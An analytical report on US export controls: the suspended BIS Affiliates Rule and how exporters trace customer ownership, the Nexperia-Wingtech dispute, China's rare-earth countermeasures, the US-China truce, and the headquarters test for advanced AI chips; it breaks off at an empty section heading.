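Control is closer to what worries BIS, because it concerns who could order a firm to hand over a machine. It is also much harder for a supplier to judge. Company registers may show that Huawei owns 4 percent of Vertilite, but not who sets a factory's production schedule. Huawei denies the alleged network involving SwaySure, and an American parts supplier has no good way to check. If a control test carried the same liability for honest mistakes as the Affiliates Rule, suppliers would take a considerable risk with every customer whose control was unclear.

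The cost argument is harder to assess because the figures come from the industry that would pay. The Semiconductor Industry Association says that even under the 50 percent rule, screening companies can reach different conclusions about who owns the same customer. It expects foreign manufacturers to replace American components rather than check every buyer, and says its members already have billions of dollars' worth of license applications waiting at BIS. The association has an interest in fewer restrictions, but a control test would add to both the checking and the backlog.

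Officials could reduce these costs by deciding themselves who controls a firm and publishing the answer. The committee already does something like this when it lists a firm such as SwaySure without citing any shareholding. It can use intelligence that no exporter has, and once it publishes a name, suppliers know that the controls apply to that firm.

BIS could also apply a stricter test to a few groups, with a 25 percent threshold for affiliates of Huawei and SMIC and the ordinary 50 percent for everyone else. The association proposed a footnote limiting the Affiliates Rule to listed companies that have diverted goods to their affiliates, or are likely to, and BIS could use a similar footnote to set the lower threshold. This would spare most exporters the extra work, but it would still not cover Huali, or firms like GMC and Jicun if they have no listed shareholders. For those firms, BIS would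 have to rely on investigations and on controls based on what a factory makes.

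## Finding out who owns a customer

Share ownership is easier to check than control because there is usually a record of it. Under the Affiliates Rule, the exporter has to find those records and correctly identify the customer's owners as of the time the goods leave. While the rule is suspended, exporters have no general duty to find out who owns a customer, though many are preparing for one.

### From a name to a decision

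Suppose an American company that makes vacuum pumps gets an order for 20 of them from a new customer, a chip manufacturer in Wuxi. The pumps are ordinary enough to need no license for China. If the rule were in force, the seller would start by searching the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the government's lists of restricted parties. The Wuxi company is not on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that this list would no longer be exhaustive, because it does not include covered affiliates, so the seller would also have to look up the company's shareholders.

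The factory company has three owners: a holding company with 45 percent, a city investment fund with 40 percent and a partnership with 15 percent. None of them is listed, so the seller has to check who owns each one. A listed foundry company owns 60 percent of the holding company. This makes the holding company a covered affiliate, so its whole 45 percent stake counts. The city government owns the fund, so the fund's stake does not count. The partnership does not publish its investors' names, so its stake may or may not count. Listed owners therefore hold at least 45 percent of the factory company and could hold as much as 60 percent.

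With complete records, the seller would have a single ownership total. If it were below 50 percent, the seller could ship after resolving any red flags. A 45 percent stake is surely a red flag, although BIS has not defined a significant minority stake. If the total were 50 percent or more, the seller would need whatever license the foundry company's entry requires. If that entry requires a license for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, most sellers would probably decline the order. The seller also has to check any purchasing agent or freight forwarder in the same way, because a covered affiliate in either role can trigger the license requirement.

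### Red Flag 29

BIS's Red Flag 29 applies when an exporter knows that a listed company or covered affiliate owns part of a foreign party to the sale but does not know how much. The exporter has to determine the percentage. If it cannot, BIS in effect treats the stake as 50 percent, and the exporter needs the license that the listed owner's entry would require, unless a license exception is available.

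The seller probably does not need to know the listed owners' exact stake, because a table in the rule's introduction describes the problem as being unable to tell whether that stake "meets the Affiliates rule". If the partnership owned 4 percent of the factory company and the city fund owned 51 percent, the listed total could not exceed 49 percent, whoever the partnership's investors were.

An exporter that applies for a license without knowing what percentage of a customer listed parties own must name the listed owners, describe its research and explain why the research failed. If BIS finds that listed parties own less than half, it returns the application with a note that no license is required, and it may publish the answer for other exporters. ArentFox Schiff asked what would happen if BIS could not determine the percentage either, and hoped that a small exporter could rely on a public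 internet search. BIS had answered neither point. It is also unclear what applicants should write in one of the boxes on the form, because the regulation requires "Affiliates rule" but BIS's FAQs, as ArentFox Schiff reports them, call for "50 percent ownership rule".

Red Flag 29 gives a customer below the ownership threshold a good reason to show the seller its records. The Wuxi company, for example, could settle the question of its ownership by producing the partnership agreement. However, the seller may also be shown false documents, since a customer just above the threshold has an equally good reason to produce them.

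### Liability without knowledge

Exporters are strictly liable under the Affiliates Rule, so they can violate it without knowing. If the Wuxi company's records were forged and the foundry company really owned half of it, shipping the pumps without a license would be a violation even if the seller had found no listed owner. Strict liability already applied to the Entity List, but the rule increases how much an exporter has to find out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, generally lets an exporter rely on what a customer says unless there is a red flag or the regulations expressly require more. The Affiliates Rule does require more, because BIS gives exporters "an affirmative responsibility to know the ownership" of the foreign companies in a transaction.

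What the exporter knew still affects the penalty. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) describes lack of knowledge as a possible mitigating factor but not a complete defense. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum civil penalty is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Criminal penalties require a willful violation. A seller that could show it had searched carefully would therefore probably face a much lighter penalty than one that had not looked.

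Deliberately avoiding information usually makes the penalty worse. BIS's guidance gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to stop customers from discussing how they will use a product. BIS can also treat what one employee knows as the company's knowledge. If a service engineer hears on a visit that the foundry company has bought a stake in the factory, the seller may be penalized even if the engineer never tells the compliance department.

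An exporter that knows its customer has a listed owner and ships without resolving Red Flag 29 is in a weaker position than one that knew nothing about the owner. BIS warned in its autumn 2025 FAQs that if the sale needed a license, it might find that the exporter had known a violation was about to occur. The shipment may be a violation even if the listed owner turns out to hold only 40 percent of the customer, because the regulation says that the exporter "must resolve the Red Flag or obtain a license" first, though BIS would have little reason to pursue such a case.

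### Does Red Flag 29 apply now?

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that Red Flag 29 and the recordkeeping rules still apply during the suspension. It is right about recordkeeping, which the EAR required long before the Affiliates Rule, but appears to be wrong about Red Flag 29.

Red Flag 29 is in part 732 of the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) stays the Affiliates Rule's amendments to that part and four others. BIS's copy of part 732 still includes Red Flag 29, with a note at the end that it was stayed until November 9, 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* (2025) also interprets the original suspension as staying every amendment. Crowell & Moring reports that the extension through January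 10, 2027, covers part 732 as well.

The suspension notice says that BIS is suspending "all changes" made by the Affiliates Rule, but some of the confusion may come from the notice itself, which gives the numbers of the instructions that would restore the rule in November 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird, Was It a Plane?* (2025) compared these numbers with the instructions in the rule. Instruction 2, which had added Red Flag 29, was not among them, so the firm wondered whether the red flag was still in force. The numbers can't refer to the rule's instructions, because they go up to 29 and the rule has only 17. They are probably left over from a draft of the notice, since the published version has no numbered instructions.

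Two of the older red flags that still apply fit new subsidiaries of listed companies well. Red Flag 24 concerns a new customer that shares senior managers or technical leaders with a listed company, particularly if the supplier used to sell the listed company similar goods. Red Flag 25 concerns a new customer that orders something designed for a customer that BIS has since listed. A toolmaker can notice either from its own sales records, without calculating shareholdings.

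### Gaps in the records

The owners of private companies are hard to identify because these companies publish little about themselves. China's public register of companies names the shareholders of an ordinary limited company. For an unlisted joint-stock company, it generally names the founders but not shareholders who bought in later. A shareholder may also hold shares for someone else under a private agreement that does not appear in any register.

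Foreigners have also found Chinese records harder to obtain. In 2023 some Chinese data services restricted access from abroad, and police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due diligence firm, and detained its local staff. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) warned that some countries might treat due diligence to identify military end users as espionage. An ordinary search for shareholders is less sensitive, but tracing the hidden owners of a company that supplies the military could carry much the same risk.

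Most large exporters buy ownership data from specialist vendors. According to the association, the vendors use different data sets, so two exporters may get different answers about the same customer. It also said in October 2025 that screening tools were unlikely to identify firms that are covered only because several owners' stakes are added together. If two listed companies each own 25 percent of a factory, a tool that looks for a single majority owner will not flag it. The association did not publish a test of the vendors' data, and the vendors' tools may have improved since October 2025.

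A database can also mislead by omitting companies, even if everything it shows is correct. The OpenSanctions page on SMIC, for example, showed 12 of its holdings but none of its three large unlisted factory companies. Old data can misstate the size of a stake. A record from 2018 would show SMIC and an affiliate with a majority of the South China factory company, although SMIC's stake has since fallen to about 40 percent. For a firm as close to the threshold as UNIC Capital, even a small error could change the result.

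BIS has not said how often exporters should repeat the check, although the association asked it to. The safest practice is to check again just before each shipment, but even that may not be enough.

### A sale from 51 to 49 percent

Suppose the rule is in force, and a listed company owns 51 percent of a factory company while a city fund owns the other 49. A supplier is due to deliver a machine to the factory company on June 15. On June 14 the listed company sells 2 percent of the shares, and the factory company tells the supplier that the rule no longer covers it.

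Whether the sale reduces the percentage of the factory that counts under the export controls depends on who bought the shares. If the buyer is another company at least half owned by the listed company, its 2 percent still counts and the total stays at 51 percent. If the buyer is a different listed company, the total also stays at 51 percent, and the factory may now face stricter terms. The total falls to 49 percent only if the buyer is neither listed nor covered by the controls, which is presumably true of the city fund.

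The supplier must then check when the machine was exported, because the license requirement applies at export, which can happen well before delivery. If the machine left the United States for this customer on May 20, the supplier needed a license because the listed company still owned 51 percent, and a sale of shares in June cannot change that. If the supplier had earlier sent the machine to Singapore for its own stock, with no particular customer in mind, the license requirement depends on who owned the factory when the machine left Singapore.

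The supplier also needs evidence that the sale was completed and not a sham. A signed agreement is not enough if the shares have not changed hands. The supplier should ask whether the buyer paid with its own money, and whether the listed company can buy the shares back or will keep receiving the dividends. The Semiconductor Industry Association suggested that BIS let exporters assess changes in ownership using company certifications, corporate reports, public statements and contract clauses that require compliance with the EAR. Most of these come from people who want the machine delivered, so a bank record of the payment would be better evidence.

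Even if the share sale is genuine, the listed company still owns 49 percent, and selling the day before delivery looks suspicious. The supplier should ask why the company sold when it did, where the machine will be installed and who will operate it. If the answers suggest that the machine will go to the listed company, General Prohibition 10 bars the delivery, however much of the customer that company owns.

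The supplier needs to keep track of the customer's ownership after delivery. If the listed company buys back 1 percent in August, its stake returns to 50 percent and the factory is covered again. The supplier may then need a license for the next spare part or software update. National Law Review advises exporters to check whether their contracts require customers to report changes of control and let the exporter hold or cancel shipments. Such clauses would help even more if a stake rose from 49 to 51 percent without the supplier's knowledge, since the supplier would be strictly liable.

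During the suspension, the change from 51 to 49 percent does not affect whether the supplier needs a license. BIS still encourages a supplier that knows of the connection to check that the factory company is a separate legal entity and that the machine is not ultimately going to the listed owner. A supplier with a long order book has another reason to check ownership now, because the rule could return between order and delivery. ArentFox Schiff points out that some products take a year or more to make and that maintenance contracts can last even longer.

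### Thousands of firms, 245 applications

BIS expected the rule to produce 245 more license applications a year. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that it would restrict thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of additional firms. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025) also said that the number of restricted firms had probably grown "well into the tens of thousands". None of the three explained how it reached its figure.

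BIS forecast 170 applications from the Entity List change, 30 from the Military End-User List and 55 from the OFAC programs, less 10 in the first year because of the temporary license for joint ventures, for a total of 245. It seems to have left out the five applications it expected from the direct product rules, which would bring the total to 250.

The association's upper estimate is plausible. It counted more than 3,000 parties on the Entity List, 400 on the Military End-User List and 13,000 under the relevant OFAC programs, or about 16,400 in all. If they averaged about 1.2 half-owned foreign affiliates each, the rule would cover about 20,000 firms. Many listed parties are individuals or small companies with no affiliates, but a few have dozens. OFAC's rule already barred Americans from dealing with many of the sanctioned parties' affiliates, so for those firms the change would mainly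 affect foreign sellers.

The best measured counts cover only a few corporate groups. The Wire China used corporate records to count more than 130 subsidiaries of SMIC and Huawei, but it included only majority stakes, which leaves out equal joint ventures. Nor can its figure be extrapolated to all listed parties. At an average of 65 subsidiaries each, 3,000 listed parties would have nearly 200,000, which is surely far too many because few of them are nearly as large as Huawei.

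BIS and the association could both be right, because BIS is counting license applications and the association is counting firms. If the rule covered 10,000 more firms, 245 applications a year would be about one for every 41 firms. Many of these firms buy nothing subject to the EAR. Others buy items that already need a license because of the destination, so the rule would not add an application. And if BIS presumes that it will deny a license, many suppliers will give up the sale instead of applying. A low number of applications is therefore poor evidence that the rule would have little effect on trade.

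### What the checks cost

BIS estimated that an application takes 29.4 minutes to file and a request for an exclusion takes 15 hours. For 245 applications and 35 requests a year, that is

(245 × 0.49) + (35 × 15) ≈ 645 hours

or about a third of one employee's working year, for every exporter and affiliate in the world put together. The estimate leaves out every ownership check that ends without an application, and those are probably most of the work. There seems to be no public estimate of the full cost. ArentFox Schiff describes the screening software as "really expensive" and suggested that companies without it wait a few months for competition to bring prices down.

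BIS anticipated the complaint about cost in the rule. It argued that companies should already be tracing ownership to comply with OFAC's sanctions, and that vendors already sell the necessary data. It added that it might publish guidance on particular firms or add them to the Entity List. The OFAC argument is reasonable for an American bank or a large American exporter, but weaker for a Malaysian distributor of American parts, which OFAC's rules may never have required to check a customer's shareholders. The association expects many such companies to avoid American products rather than trace ownership. Some ownership research will be necessary whatever happens to the rule, since under its new AI-chip controls BIS expects exporters to keep records of how data centers check who owns their customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

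The association also argues that the rule would mostly affect goods with few or no other controls, which foreign competitors can easily supply. Allied governments have no equivalent of the Entity List, so their companies could often make the sale instead. The association is broadly right about what the rule adds, because advanced AI chips already need a license for China whoever the buyer is. BIS justifies the rule by the risk of diversion, but that does not address the problem of substitutes. If the Wuxi factory can buy equally good pumps from a foreign company outside the EAR, denying it American pumps does little to slow it down.

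Licensing delays are harder to predict. The association said in October 2025 that BIS had greatly slowed processing of applications for some markets and temporarily stopped it for others. BIS receives tens of thousands of applications a year, so the forecast 245 additional applications would add less than 1 percent. But the number could be much higher if cautious exporters apply whenever they cannot determine an ownership percentage. BIS expected to save time because it would have to list fewer subsidiaries individually.

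The association says this saving comes mostly from shifting the government's work to companies. It proposed that BIS help vendors align their data so all exporters could screen against a consistent list. That would reduce disagreements between vendors, but firms missing from the list could still be covered. BIS would have to decide whether an exporter that relied on the list in good faith would still be strictly liable.

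## The rule's six weeks in force and its suspension

Exporters had to make these ownership checks for only six weeks, from September 29 to November 9, 2025. At the rate BIS had forecast, six weeks would have produced about 28 additional license applications. Governments had already reacted by October 9. The Dutch government had intervened at a chipmaker that the rule covered, and China had stopped some of that company's exports and announced broad controls on rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and polishing powders. At the end of October, the United States agreed to suspend the rule as part of a trade truce.

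The suspension applies only from November 10, so an exporter who shipped to a covered affiliate in October without a required license still violated the rule.

### Nexperia and its owner

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes transistors, diodes and other simple chips. It ships more than 110 billion of them a year, many to carmakers. The company grew out of Philips's chip division. According to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan. Wingtech holds the shares through Yuching, a Hong Kong holding company.

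BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia is a separate company, so it could keep buying American equipment and software until the Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29. Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, so the rule applied without any need to add up stakes. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) acknowledged that the rule affected the company and cited a 60-day grace period, meaning BIS's temporary license. That license allowed some shipments to the Netherlands, but probably none to Nexperia's factory in China, because the factory was not a joint venture.

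The rule restricted what Nexperia could buy, not what it could sell, so carmakers were still free to buy its chips.

In late 2023 Nexperia began talks with the Dutch economics ministry about security concerns. Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) describes a plan by Dutch and European managers for an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a public share sale. Zhang Xuezheng, who was Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's controlling owner, called the plan "unacceptable".

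On June 12, 2025, more than three months before BIS published the rule, State Department officials discussed Nexperia with the Dutch government. According to minutes quoted by the Amsterdam court, the US officials called it "problematic" that the Chinese owner was still chief executive and said he would almost certainly have to leave the post. Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025) adds that they also wanted Nexperia to be more separate from Wingtech.

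### The Dutch order and the Amsterdam court

On September 30, one day after the rule took effect, the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia, the first time a minister had used the 1952 law. His order allowed him, for up to a year, to block decisions that could harm the company's production capacity, expertise or survival. The state did not take ownership, and normal production could continue. The order became public only on October 12.

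On October 1, several Nexperia directors applied to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which can investigate how a company is run and change its management in the meantime. On October 7 the court suspended Zhang, appointed an outside director with a deciding vote, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. The finance chief, Stefan Tilger, became interim chief executive.

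Much of the case against Zhang concerned silicon wafers. He had Nexperia order $200 million worth from another of his companies, although Nexperia needed only about a third of that. The judges found a conflict of interest and wrote that the conduct "bordered on recklessness". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the supplier was in financial difficulty at the time.

In February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered a full investigation of Nexperia and kept its temporary measures in place. The court found valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia was run properly, but it will rule on whether there was mismanagement only after the investigators report, and only if asked. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* also explains that Yuching still owns the shares but has temporarily lost its majority of the votes.

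### China's export stop

On October 4, China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components. Taylor Wessing dates the ban to October 14, but Nexperia and the Dutch minister give the earlier date, which is before the court suspended Zhang.

Nexperia makes its wafers mainly in Germany and Britain, then sends them to plants in Asia that cut them into chips, package them and test them. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, according to the head of its Chinese unit, cited in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Nexperia's plants in Malaysia and the Philippines could not replace that much output quickly.

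The Dutch side made the shortage worse in October when it stopped sending wafers to the Chinese factories, which it said had not paid. Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers* reports that Honda had to suspend production at factories in China and Japan. Mercedes-Benz was among the carmakers looking for substitutes, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Other companies made suitable chips, but the European carmakers' association told Just Auto, a trade publication, that approving them for use in cars and raising output would take several months. Stocks of Nexperia's chips might last only weeks.

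China announced on November 1 that it would ease the export stop, and it began letting companies apply for exceptions. Karremans suspended his order on November 19 but still required Nexperia to tell him about transfers of equipment or know-how between its sites. The court's measures did not depend on his order and stayed in force.

A year later, the company is still split. The Chinese unit has found other wafer suppliers and is running the Dongguan plant again. By March 2026 it was making small batches of chips on 12-inch wafers, a size that the Dutch company does not produce. Each side is also suing the other:

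- In May 2026, Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control. In August it announced that the court there had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment unit.
- Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting up a competing supply chain, as reported by Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.
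- On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court forbade Wingtech to obstruct Nexperia's business and ordered it to withdraw claims from the Chinese court, with penalties of up to €300 million.

Wingtech plans to appeal against the November ruling and maintains that it has no legal effect in China, according to the Chinese state media outlet Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Tilger, Nexperia's interim CEO, says the company could still reunite with its Chinese operations in TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). He also raises the possibility that the Dutch company could take a stake in the Chinese business, and says that Wingtech should receive compensation if the split becomes permanent.

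### How much of this the US rule caused

The Dutch government denies that it acted for Washington. Karremans told parliament in a letter dated October 14 that he had taken no instructions from any country and consulted none (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). He said he acted because Zhang was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned. In a second letter, dated November 19, he added that there had been plans to close or greatly shrink Nexperia's European production and research sites (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

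The court likewise says the minister's order played no role in its February decision, but the US rule did come up in the court's reasoning. In October 2025 the judges noted that Nexperia had promised the Dutch state to change its governance because of the 50 percent rule, and had not done so. In February they found signs that Zhang had changed strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", dropped agreements with the ministry and limited the powers of European managers. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) also mentions efforts to get Nexperia exempted from the rule.

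The rule's license requirements can hardly have caused the Dutch intervention, because they had applied for only one day. The expectation of the rule probably mattered much more. It gave the European managers an urgent reason to separate Nexperia from Wingtech, and it may have given Zhang a reason to move the business somewhere they could not control. But it does not explain why he would order from his own supplier three times as many wafers as the company needed, and that order would have troubled a court even without the rule.

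Carmakers ran short of chips because China stopped exports and wafer deliveries were halted, neither of which the US rule required. China's reason for stopping exports is less clear, because its notice came within days of both the US rule and the Dutch order. The notice named a single company, which suggests that China was responding to the Dutch order. But China lifted the stop as part of a settlement with the United States, so it evidently did not treat the two disputes as separate.

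Nexperia will become a covered affiliate again if the rule returns. The court has taken away most of Wingtech's votes, but the rule is based on ownership, and Yuching still owns the shares. Nexperia would have an unusually good case for an exclusion, because its listed owner cannot currently make it hand anything over and the chief executive whom US officials objected to is gone. Its Chinese unit would have a much weaker case, because it no longer follows instructions from Nijmegen. The End-User Review Committee could treat the two differently.

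### Other foreign firms with listed investors

BIS published no list of covered affiliates, so there is no official record of which other foreign chip firms the rule covered. Chinese investors had bought several such firms before 2025. A group led by JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, both now on the Entity List, owned Nexperia before Wingtech bought it. In 2020 Wise Road also agreed to buy UTAC, a Singapore company that packages and tests chips.

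UTAC is harder to classify than Nexperia because its status, like UNIC Capital's, probably depends on how BIS treats investment partnerships. If BIS measures ownership by capital contributed, the rule covered UTAC only if listed or covered investors had provided at least half of the money behind it. Wise Road could therefore run a foreign chip company that was outside the rule, while Nexperia remains inside it even though Wingtech opposes its managers.

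### China's rare-earth controls

On October 9, China's commerce ministry issued six notices on rare earths, lithium batteries and very hard industrial materials. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a ministry spokesman presented them as a response to both diversion and the US rule of September 29.

The notice that alarmed foreign companies most was No. 61, because it applied to sales between countries outside China. Under China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025), the notice's original text, a foreign company needed a Chinese license to export:

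- certain foreign-made goods, if specified Chinese rare-earth items made up 0.1 percent or more of their value
- specified rare-earth goods made abroad with Chinese mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology
- specified rare-earth goods that came from China

Under the 0.1 percent threshold, a product worth $10,000 would have needed a license if it contained $10 worth of the specified materials. But the threshold applied only to goods named in the notice's annex. *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the controls as covering foreign-made products with even trace amounts of Chinese rare earths, which makes them sound broader than they were.

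The notice also had a 50 percent ownership test, which Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes as newly introduced. The ministry would in principle refuse applications to supply companies on China's export control list or its watch list, and would treat their subsidiaries and branches the same way if the listed company held 50 percent or more. The test had less effect than the American one because sellers already needed a licence to supply these goods to any foreign customer, so ownership affected only whether the ministry would grant one. The notice gave no method for combining several owners' stakes or for counting ownership through several tiers.

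Under a separate clause for advanced chips, the ministry would decide case by case on exports for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment to produce them. That covers the most advanced work of TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, along with their toolmakers. The clause would have let China delay supplies to any of these companies without giving a general reason, though it did not ban exports to them. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* reports that the Dutch toolmaker ASML was preparing for disruption.

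China suspended the notice on November 7, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement No. 61 of 2025 of the Ministry of Commerce* (2025). The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to begin on December 1, so the 0.1 percent threshold never took effect.

The US rule may well have determined when China published these controls and how it justified them, but the ministry had probably prepared most of them already. Six detailed notices are a lot to write in ten days, and a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi was only weeks away. Still, China had some reason to feel misled. In *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, CSIS describes an understanding from June 2025 that China would license rare-earth exports and the United States would, at least implicitly, refrain from new export controls.

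### The truce and its extension

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, and agreed to a one-year truce. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the central exchange was that the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule and China would suspend its restrictions on rare earths. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, adds that the United States lowered tariffs and that Xi promised to curb chemicals used to make fentanyl.

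BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10. Its notice did not mention China, rare earths or the truce. The rule would return automatically when the year ended unless officials acted to extend the suspension.

On September 23, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would last two more months, through January 10, 2027, according to National Law Review (2026). The announcement did not itself extend the rule's suspension, and for six weeks exporters did not know whether BIS would do so. BIS issued the extension on November 5 and published it on November 9, the day before the rule was due to take effect again. Crowell & Moring notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension and did not say whether it would change the rule before restoring it.

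National Law Review expects the rule to apply from January 10, but January 11 seems more likely because the suspension lasts through January 10. An exporter planning a shipment that weekend would be wise to check the final wording or wait.

China's suspensions have their own end dates. According to Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls*, the suspension of a December 2024 notice ends on November 27, 2026. China had put that notice into effect the day after that month's Entity List additions. The longer truce implies that China would extend its suspensions too, but a promise between governments does not change either country's regulations until the responsible ministry acts.

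### Was the rule worth trading?

BIS had defended the Affiliates Rule as necessary for national security, but six weeks later it suspended the rule for a trade deal. This will make it harder for BIS to persuade companies and allied governments that ownership controls are necessary, and it gives China a reason to respond to the next control as it did to this one. *Why Do Western Governments Keep Folding to China*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for domestic manufacturing, presents the deal as another case of governments giving in because China is the only supplier of many goods.

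The suspension probably has its largest practical effect on chipmaking equipment. By January 10 it will have lasted 14 months. In that time SMIC's three big unlisted factory companies, for example, could buy any American machine or part that did not need a license for some other reason. They can keep what they bought if the rule returns. The suspension matters much less for advanced AI chips, which need a license for China anyway.

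The United States got a real but limited benefit in return. Chipmakers and their suppliers avoided a licensing system that could have delayed materials and parts worldwide, many of which had no quick substitute. But China kept the rare-earth controls it had introduced in April 2025, so the deal mainly prevented a new restriction and returned both countries to roughly where they had been in September.

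Whether that was a good deal for the United States depends partly on what China would have done without the Affiliates Rule. If China would have published the October notices anyway, the United States stopped a serious threat by giving up a new and little-used rule, which seems a small concession. If the rule provoked the notices, the United States gave it up only to undo the damage and would have been better off never issuing it. The evidence suggests something in between, since China seems to have had the notices ready but might not have published them without the rule.

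*The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026) argues that American chip controls will outlast China's power over rare earths. If this is right, a pause benefits the United States more than China, provided that other countries use it to build mines, refineries and magnet factories. But these take years to build, and the truce now runs for only two months at a time. A short suspension was a reasonable way to avoid a supply crisis. Each extension is harder to defend, because the factories covered by the rule can keep adding equipment while China can restore its controls at any time.

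## AI chips: the headquarters test and rented computing

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule makes little difference to advanced AI chips, because a separate ownership test applies to them. Exporters need a license to send these chips to any foreign country if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 destination. The requirement applies even if neither company is on a list. Since November 19, 2026, BIS has also used this test to restrict the rental of computing power in foreign data centers.

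### Headquarters and ultimate parents

BIS considers both where a company has its headquarters and where it is incorporated. This is sensible because several of China's largest technology groups are run from China but have a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) uses the terms "headquartered" and "ultimate parent company" without defining either. In separate advice to chip exporters, the Bureau recommends checking a new customer's date of incorporation and ownership structure, but does not specify how large a stake makes a company a parent. In ordinary usage, a company's headquarters is where its senior managers run it, and its ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of majority owners.

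On that reading, a Singapore company wholly owned by a Beijing company clearly meets the test. It would need a license even if it had its own managers and customers in Singapore. The Affiliates Rule, which is not in force, would cover the same company only if its Chinese owner were listed.

The headquarters test is harder to apply to an equal joint venture. Suppose a Chinese company and a Japanese company each own half of a data-center business run from Osaka. Neither has a majority, so the venture may have no ultimate parent in China, though arguably it has two parents. If the Chinese partner appoints the chief executive or has a casting vote, it looks much more like the parent. The Affiliates Rule would give a definite answer at exactly 50 percent, but the headquarters test has no published ownership threshold. A chip seller would be wise to ask BIS before shipping.

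A firm with a 40 percent Chinese owner is probably outside the test if one Singapore company owns the other 60 percent, since that company is the parent. If the 60 percent is spread among funds that rarely vote, the Chinese shareholder may control the firm in practice. That would make it a parent only if BIS counts control as well as majority ownership, which the guidance leaves open.

### What changed in May 2026

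At the end of May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that BIS had closed a loophole through which overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies were buying advanced chips. However, a BIS spokesperson quoted by Tolomia (2026) said that the agency's May 31 guidance clarified requirements in place since 2023.

The text of the guidance supports the spokesperson. BIS introduced the headquarters requirement on November 17, 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for licensing AI chips worldwide, made the requirement for the most powerful chips part of a new worldwide requirement in a different section of the regulations. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that plan. Companies then asked whether BIS was still enforcing the older headquarters requirement in countries that had needed no license before the Diffusion Rule, and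 BIS said it was.

The guidance clarified an existing license requirement and did not create a new one. The earlier misunderstanding was avoidable, because Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a note on the 2025 announcement, already listed companies with a parent in China among those that still needed licenses. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* confirmed that the guidance also applied to servers and other equipment containing the chips.

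The number of chips that overseas subsidiaries had bought is much less certain. One source in the South China Morning Post, as cited by Tom's Hardware, thought the number of servers was probably in the hundreds of thousands, but a single source is weak evidence for such a large figure. BIS evidently expected some of these chips to be in use, because it told genuine data-center operators that they did not have to stop using or servicing their equipment "until further notice". In the same document, it referred companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, so it probably did not consider the past purchases lawful.

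An exporter that needs a license may still get one. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau.

### From buying chips to renting them

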